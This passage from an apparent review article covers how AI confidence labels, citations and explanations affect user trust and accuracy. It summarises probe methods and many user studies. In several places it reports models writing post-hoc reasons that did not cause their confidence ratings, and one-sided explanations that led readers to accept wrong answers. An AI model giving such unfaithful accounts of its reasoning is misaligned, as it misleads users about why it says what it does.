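These findings suggest that a rating can reflect a real internal state even when the reason given for it does not. This is an inference, because the researchers never asked a model to explain its rating, and Kumaran and colleagues told the model not to in their main prompt. But if the confidence exists before anyone requests a rating, a reason the model writes afterwards played no part in forming that confidence. The model may write the reason by looking for something in the question or answer that would justify the number.

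A model might label the claim that Thomas Vane designed the Harrow Point lighthouse "uncertain" and explain that records from the period are often incomplete. It may have stored low confidence as it finished the name, before writing that explanation. The rating could then fairly reflect the model's state even if incomplete records did not affect it. Researchers could test this by replacing the activation at the line break with one from a high-confidence answer, then asking for a rating and a reason. If the model now rated the claim highly and wrote that Vane's role is well documented, the reason would be a post-rationalization, because only the activation had changed. A model that reasons before it answers is a different case, because its written steps can influence the confidence that follows.

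### Probes that label claims during writing

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on Claude's verdicts score every token as the model produces it, without anyone asking the model for a rating. This adds almost no computation. The score for a name, date or citation is the highest score among its tokens, so in training the probes learn to focus on the part that is wrong, which in "born in 2002" may be only the final "02".

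The results are not yet good enough to rely on. With the threshold set so that the simple probe wrongly flagged 10% of supported items in long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, it caught 64.5% of the fabricated ones. In an answer with 80 supported items and 20 fabricated ones, it would flag about 13 fabrications and 8 supported items. A stronger version caught 72%, but it adjusts the weights of the model it monitors, so developers have to limit how much the model's answers change. Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and decline to answer when a score was high. Reducing errors substantially this way also eliminated about half the correct answers.

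The probes test for fabricated items, so they can miss false connections between real ones. If Thomas Vane was a real engineer who built a different lighthouse, his name might not raise the score, even though the claim is false.

Deciding what a product should display as evidence for such a label is hard. Highlighting the token with the highest score is faithful to the labeler, because that token determined the label, but it shows the reader only where the problem may be. The full calculation is also faithful but would mean nothing to a reader. The web pages Claude found are evidence for the training labels, but the probe doesn't use any pages when it runs. A page from a later search could help the reader check the claim, but it would not have influenced the label. A more modest option is to show the probe's record, such as the share of test items with similar scores that turned out to be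 fabricated.

None of these would show why the answering model made the claim. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect. This is an example of the gap that Barez and colleagues warned about. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe built on one model could detect fabrications in another model's text, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the model it was built on. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that using a model's own activations gives a small advantage at most.

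## Experiments on how people read displayed confidence

A designer has to decide how to show readers a model's estimated confidence, whatever method produced the estimate. An estimate of 0.6 for the claim about Thomas Vane could appear as "likely", "60% confident" or an orange underline, and readers may understand each differently.

### What "likely" means to different people

Psychologists studied such phrases long before chatbots existed, often using reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tie each term to a range of probabilities. Even official definitions differ between organizations. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% in IPCC reports, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% at NATO.

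*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found that readers in 24 countries and 17 languages took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended. The news site Grist reported that these readers put "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, at between 55% and 90%. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which reviews this research, notes that the meanings readers gave to different terms overlapped heavily, that readers sometimes reversed the order of the terms, and that giving people the official table helped only slightly.

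Experts also vary in how they interpret probability words. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche. The lowest estimate was 8 slopes in 100. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to a forecaster, in which case the meaning of "likely" depends on the subject.

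The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to use a term such as "likely" fairly consistently, although some studies dispute this. It also reports that different people use the same term very differently. A developer therefore can't fix a label by finding a better word, because a word that suits one reader will mislead another. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print a range beside each term, narrowed where the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", and a chatbot could do the same.

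### "Probably true" and "well evidenced"

A claim can be improbable even when the evidence about its probability is strong. For example, a fair die is unlikely to land on six, and the evidence for that probability is excellent. Some scientific reports therefore rate probability and strength of evidence on separate scales. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report in which extreme heat events are "virtually certain" to increase as the world warms, followed by "(high confidence)" to describe the strength of the evidence.

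Readers tend to confuse how likely an outcome is with how much experts agree about it. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described in positive terms, such as "a small probability". Both phrases convey a low probability, and neither indicates how much scientists agree.

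A label on the claim about Vane could cause the same confusion. A label of "60%" might mean that the only source is a passing remark in a tourist leaflet, or that two good records name different designers.

A percentage states confidence precisely, but readers may disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups with labels such as "85%" and "30%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked" the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between interpretations within one interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each interpretation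 is, but the differences matter because they can affect whether someone checks the answer for errors.

### The gap between a model's confidence and a reader's

Most chatbots display no confidence label, so readers have to judge from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models predate 2025, so the figures for the models are dated, but people may well read newer models' prose in much the same way.

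The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They scored both kinds of confidence by their calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

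ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

If someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, their confidence is off by 0.3. If they give ten others a 60% chance and five are right, it is off by 0.1. Their calibration error is the average of the two, 0.20. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs, which here measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

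| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

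With ordinary explanations, the discrimination gap was large for every model, at 0.14 to 0.19. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2 but only 0.02 for GPT-4o.

People mostly erred by trusting the answers too much, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the model's confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who trusted the model in line with its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident in this experiment.

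#### Length and wording

In a second set of experiments, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Each step up in certainty raised people's confidence. Longer explanations also raised it, but did not make people better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version.

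Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to answers with confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to those above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" to the rest. Both gaps narrowed (see the "matched wording" rows in the table).

Participants saw wording assigned without regard to the model's confidence, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so nobody in the study used a system with matched wording. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's matched wording gave an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203. Both figures are still better than those for ordinary explanations, but the gain is smaller than the one in the table.

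Better judgments about the model didn't produce better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model even when they doubted it. When they overrode its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The reasons given with this wording were also post-rationalizations, because the prompt gave the model its own answer and told it to explain why it was not sure. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. It then explained that it was unsure because the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version ended by switching to a wrong answer.

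### "I'm not sure" and other hedges

The effect of a hedge can also depend on whether it is in the first person. In 2024, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim, Liao and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, and an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. This may be because the impersonal version can suggest that the subject itself is unsettled, whereas "I'm not sure" points to a weakness in this particular answer.

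Some hedges also give a reason for the doubt. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, one low-confidence version of a gardening answer included a warning that few sources listed the same instructions. If a real system added this warning because its token probabilities were low, it would give the wrong reason for the doubt, and the reader might waste time comparing gardening guides.

That experiment was much larger than the interviews, with 5,151 American adults. Each studied one screenshot of a chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some participants saw no indicator, while others saw source icons, a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, or source icons with a hedge in the text. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer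 was right.

High-confidence answers scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, and low-confidence answers scored 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was about the same (3.78 versus 3.63), even though one of the wrong answers recommended starting the drug at five times the correct dose.

The confidence wording in Steyvers and colleagues' study had a much stronger effect than the label in Warren and colleagues' study. The wording came at the start of the explanation, and participants judged 40 answers, so they could compare "I am not sure" with "I am sure". Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare labels. People may respond weakly to a label when they first see one and more strongly when they use labels regularly.

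Most interviewees preferred percentages to words, yet percentages produced the least initial trust in the experiment. That doesn't make them a worse design, because distrusting an answer marked as low confidence is reasonable. The low version displayed "30%", which is harder to overlook than "low confidence". A display that raises average trust is an improvement only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones.

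### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues compared scores at three levels of detail, with 48 people in each of four groups. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could also open links or search the web.

| What the group saw | Source of the scores | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
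|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| A bar for the whole answer | The model's stated number | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A diagram of reasoning steps | Stated numbers for each step, then adjusted | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words shaded by uncertainty | Token probabilities | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram barely changed agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made people check less often. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group without scores. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

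Agreement rose without a gain in accuracy, as would be expected if the shading made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement would add about as many errors as correct answers. All four groups agreed more with right answers than with wrong ones, and no display significantly widened that difference.

These results can't establish that the level of detail caused the changes, because each level used a different method of measuring uncertainty. Token probabilities may reflect a choice between two wordings, and the number a model states may reflect its tendency to sound confident. The levels also differed in visual form, and the diagram added content by laying out arguments for and against the answer. One participant who didn't check said the tool had already summarized the key information, so the extra text could have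 reduced checking even without scores.

Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design as realistic because real systems use different methods at different levels of detail. They also reviewed the displays to remove obvious conflicts, such as a low score for the whole answer beside high scores for every step. The study is therefore a fair comparison of three possible products. To isolate the effect of the level of detail, a researcher could calculate one set of word scores, average them over each step and over the whole answer, and display all three versions in the same colours. The rise in agreement also needs to be replicated, because it was only just statistically significant and the researchers tested about ten outcomes.

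### Colour-coding, preference and trust

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked which way of displaying confidence people prefer. Their 208 participants, all IBM employees, took part in one of two experiments. They saw a question, an answer containing errors, and a source they were told to treat as accurate. They first rated the plain answer, then six marked versions. Three versions marked whole phrases and three marked single terms. In each set, one version coloured everything on a scale from red to green, one coloured only the doubtful parts, and one added numerical scores.

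People liked colour-coding of every phrase best in both experiments. It also raised trust, from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. Ratings for ease of checking rose from 4.29 to 4.74 in the first experiment and from 4.81 to 5.03 in the second, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Putting a number on every term made checking seem harder in the second experiment, with a rating of 3.57.

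Do and colleagues did not measure whether the colours helped anyone find errors. They set the scores so that the colours would mark mistakes they had planted. They did this by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they used a program that compared the altered text with a correct version. A real labeler would sometimes colour a true phrase red or a false one green, so the ratings are evidence about how people respond to accurate colours.

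The researchers suggest that the markings may also help people calibrate their trust. People who had thought the plain answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the colours, and people who had spotted problems raised theirs. But the group that lowered its trust had only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Groups chosen for unusually high or low first ratings also tend to move towards the average when they rate again, whatever they see in between.

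Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite effect on trust. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews. Highlighting the text by confidence made people trust the information less and less willing to share it. According to the paper's summary, this happened whether the confidence was high or low. However, the displays contained either orange low-confidence highlights alone or a mixture of orange and green, so the experiment didn't test high-confidence highlights by themselves.

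The two results are compatible because the ratings measured different things. Do and colleagues asked about trust in the system, and a system that flags its own errors gives people a reason to trust it more. Li and Aral asked whether the information was accurate, believable and complete, and orange highlights give people a reason to doubt the information. A developer who reports only that a label "increased trust" leaves out what people trusted and whether that trust was deserved.

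### Choosing what to check

Long answers can contain dozens of doubtful statements, and a reader has time to check only a few. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, describes how each might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used the tool on one answer and a simpler display, which labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support, on another. For each answer, they could make five checks before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

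With U-Lens, people spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on the items they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance in a study this small. Both displays used the same method to turn model signals into scores, so much of the benefit probably came from pointing to smaller pieces of text and ranking them.

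The result may also explain why confidence displays so often fail to improve accuracy. A label can direct someone to the right sentence, but the person still has to find out whether it is true. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study also had difficulty with this. One said they had checked the answers carefully and felt very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

### Labels that overstate or understate confidence

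People rarely notice when a system's confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

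| Average confidence displayed | Took the AI's advice | Noticed the miscalibration | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 28.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | Not applicable | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 26.2% | 7.2 points |

People lost much of the benefit of the advice when the displayed confidence scores were ten percentage points too high or too low. They accepted more wrong suggestions when the scores were inflated and rejected more correct ones when the scores were deflated. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right.

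In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people about the AI's calibration and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. But they also lost trust in the AI's suggestions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Their results were no better overall. Correcting the scores would have been more useful than warning people about them.

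After participants had rated the chatbot, Warren and colleagues revealed whether its answer was right. A wrong answer with a high-confidence label damaged trust especially badly, so they suggest that designers may prefer to err on the side of low confidence. In the photograph task, however, understating confidence reduced accuracy about as much as overstating it. Caution makes more sense for a drug dose, where following bad advice may do more harm than ignoring good advice, but we can't tell from a photograph task how cautious to be with claims in chatbot answers.

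### Text without a label

When a system marks only some claims, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a precedent from misinformation research. Pennycook and colleagues found an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some content make people trust unlabeled content more because they assume it has passed a fact check.

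*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of parts of an answer, warns of the same risk with chatbots. The risk is greatest when a model makes the same false claim in every sample, because the claim then stays unmarked and the reader may take the missing mark as approval.

There seem to be no direct experiments on this effect in AI answers. A suitable test would be to plant an error in an unmarked claim, show one group the answer with other claims marked and a second group the answer with no marks, and compare how many people in each group find the error. In the U-Lens study, which is only suggestive, six of the 18 participants worried that following the tool's suggestions broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Colouring every phrase, as Do and colleagues' participants preferred, would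 at least distinguish "checked and supported" from "not checked", if the system had really checked the green phrases.

Marks in an answer can also make people more likely to accept it. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights facts from the question and the places where a model's reasoning uses them. In a test with 63 students, the highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% but tended to make the students believe the answer was right. The paper points out that models are right more often than wrong in practice, so this tendency could still raise the share of correct verdicts. But people check answers mainly to catch the wrong ones, where added belief does harm.

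## Experiments on what evidence and explanations do to people's decisions

Evidence beside a label helps readers if it leads them to accept more correct claims or fewer wrong ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

Counting how often people agree with the system can't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose people judge 100 yes-or-no answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, with one of three invented displays:

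| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Display A | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Display B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60 | 80 |

People shown Display A accept 20 more answers but don't judge them any better, while people shown Display B accept the same total number as before but make 20 more correct judgments.

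The result also depends on how often the system is right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and people accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, Display A would raise correct judgments from 68 to 84, because most of the extra answers they accepted would be right. Many experiments make half the answers wrong so that there are enough errors to study. This makes a display that only persuades people to accept more answers look worse than it would with a more accurate system.

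### Documents in the same window and links to other sites

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from an AI system. For each claim, participants saw the system's verdict (true or false), a certainty percentage and two documents they could open in the same window. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read a CLUE-generated explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose to use the verdict or "do more research".

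| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used incorrect verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Based the decision on the documents | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Based the decision on the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| People who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Overall, people used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They named the documents as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. People who had an explanation read fewer documents but made similar decisions. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect only medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one.

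All three groups in Warren and colleagues' experiment had the documents, so the results can't establish the researchers' conclusion that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the system's output successfully. Participants may have recognized some wrong verdicts from their own knowledge or because the verdicts seemed implausible. Measuring the effect of the documents would require a group without them.

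The researchers also edited the explanations by hand, making those for each claim similar in length and format and adding missing information about the key phrases or the certainty percentage. The results therefore apply to edited explanations, and a product that displayed the raw text might do worse. Some of the edited uncertainty explanations were still confusing. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, one explanation cited a headline as contradicting the claim, then cited words from the same headline as agreeing with it.

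Participants could choose "do more research" without finding an error, and they faced no penalty for doing so in this experiment. Warren and colleagues added this option because people in early trials, when asked whether a claim was true, often read the documents and ignored the AI. The final experiment therefore measures people's willingness to use a verdict, not their ability to work out the truth.

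The researchers removed the names of the documents' sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know the sources. Some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style or its use of statistics, so a passage full of numbers may convince people even when they don't know where the numbers come from.

#### When the evidence is a link

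*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to web pages, or both. People clicked at least one link 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the type of answer, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any.

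Several differences in design could explain the gap. Theta's links led to other websites, while the documents in the fact-checking study opened beside the claim. The fact-checking explanations also referred to specific documents. People may also check more carefully when their task is to assess a claim than when they are answering trivia questions.

Unlike the fact-checking study, this one can show what providing sources does, because some answers had none:

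| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When answers came without links or an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

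Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on the system's accuracy. Based on the figures in the table, links alone would lead to more correct answers only if Theta were wrong more than about 43% of the time. With a more accurate system, the explanation would help more by persuading people to accept right answers than it would hurt by persuading them to accept wrong ones. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a more accurate system.

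When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. Some of that difference may be due to who chose to click rather than the effect of clicking.

ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers, and the researchers obtained the links separately from the search service Perplexity, so the links could not have contributed to the answers. They still helped because the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and could therefore contradict a wrong answer. This is good evidence that sources can improve decisions even if the answering model never used them. A system that searches only for pages that agree with its answer might not provide the same benefit, because it could find a page with the same mistake.

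### Explanations that argue for an answer

Some products have a second model read the source and report whether it supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with giving people the source. Their 162 participants checked 15 pieces of information, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of these answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation.

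Irons and colleagues report the first three rows of the table below. The last two rows follow from them. If a is the share of right answers that people accepted and c is the share of wrong answers that they rejected, then:

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
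|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, but people given the model's explanation missed well over half the errors. They also accepted almost every right answer, which offset the missed errors in their overall accuracy. The harm was mostly in lists and summaries, where checking an answer requires combining information from several parts of the article. For short answers such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

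People rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs. But those who read the explanations trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the paragraphs. Measuring only trust in the explanations would have missed this effect.

The explanations were a harsh test of this approach because the researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, while participants believed a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model still sometimes pointed out an error. A labeler told to look for errors might help people catch more of them. The researchers also excluded responses from participants who rarely opened the evidence, so the results describe people who looked at it.

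An explanation can also expose a wrong answer by contradicting it. In Kim and colleagues' study, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and they were for different questions than the consistent ones, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

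#### Arguments on both sides

A system could instead give reasons to doubt its answer as well as reasons to believe it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, five groups of 25 high school graduates, could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

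One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of four explanations: R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
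| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The measure depends on the system's accuracy. Someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50% in this experiment, but only 10% with a system that was wrong 10% of the time.

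In Palod and colleagues' experiment, one-sided explanations increased people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while chains of thought increased acceptance only of right ones. People were as accurate with the chain of thought as with the two-sided explanation, and false trust was highest when they saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues go further than these figures support when they conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

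People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided explanation, at 46.9% compared with 54.2% for the answer alone. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is roughly seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations deserve a larger test, especially for labels such as "uncertain", where a reader needs to know the reasons for and against the claim.

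Explanations of uncertainty have been tested even less with experts. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) reports what is effectively a pilot study, in which five medical experts answered nine questions about images of blood cells.

### Citations, trust and checking

An interface can also show where an answer's quotations depart from the source. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such an interface with 26 professionals, including journalists, film-makers and game designers. Participants developed story ideas about climate change with an AI that quoted from a collection of 162 documents. In one 20-minute task, the quotations had ordinary numbered citations. In the other, the system also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, and clicking the underline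 opened the document at the matching text.

The underline's colour depended on how closely the quotation matched the document. A word-for-word match scored 1.0, substantial overlap scored between 0.4 and 1.0, and a match on only a few keywords scored below 0.4. Quotations that scored at least 0.8 were underlined in green, those from 0.4 to 0.8 in yellow, and lower ones in red. Because this comparison alone determined the colour, the matching text was a faithful explanation of the label. But a green underline didn't mean that the quotation was true or supported the sentence around it.

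The warnings were usually right. The system marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 and found 79 errors. The AI had fabricated 37 quotations, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not check the green quotations in the same way, so the results don't show how many errors the system missed.

With the underlines, average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. People also hovered over citations or underlines more often, an average of 21.4 times each instead of 3.5, which Xu and colleagues interpret as more checking. But 525 of the 555 hovers recorded with the underlined version were over the underlines, which the ordinary version didn't have. People hovered over the numbered citations only about 1.2 times each, compared with 3.5 in the ordinary version.

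The number of times people opened a source rose from 1.8 to 2.6, but the increase could be due to chance. People did pay more attention to doubtful quotations, with an average of 3.2 pointer movements for each low-confidence underline and 0.9 for each high-confidence one. The study did not measure whether they used fewer false quotations in their stories, so it can't show whether the extra trust and attention led to better decisions.

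#### Irrelevant and invented citations

If people rarely open citations, a system might gain trust by citing anything at all. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The system cited either web pages it found by searching for text related to the answer or random pages it had found for other people's questions.

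Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a statistical model that adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none. Random citations raised it by 0.126 points, which was 0.268 less than relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust, even when the citations are random. The evidence is weaker for random citations, because their net effect is small and the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

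People checked the citations, by moving the pointer over one to see its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When people checked random citations, their average rating of the answers was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers without citations. The apparent benefit of an irrelevant citation may therefore disappear when someone checks it. People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but the study can't show whether checking reduced trust or people checked because they already had doubts.

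Li and Aral also tested invalid references in their experiment on Google's AI Overviews. Adding reference links made people trust the information more and made them more willing to share it, and both effects were about the same whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. In Ding and colleagues' study, random citations came from unrelated questions, so their addresses could look obviously wrong. An invented reference can look relevant until someone tries to open it, which may be why people in Li and Aral's study trusted information with invented references about as much as information with valid ones.

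Both experiments measured trust, and Li and Aral also measured willingness to share. Neither tested whether irrelevant citations made people accept more wrong answers. An experiment to test this would show people right and wrong answers with relevant citations, irrelevant citations or none, and ask them to decide whether to accept each one. Kim and colleagues' experiment had most of this design but used only relevant sources.

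### Learning when to rely on a system

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which systems deserve their trust. Participants answered 30 questions about topics such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. After each discussion, they could change their answer. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer, and others always for the wrong one.

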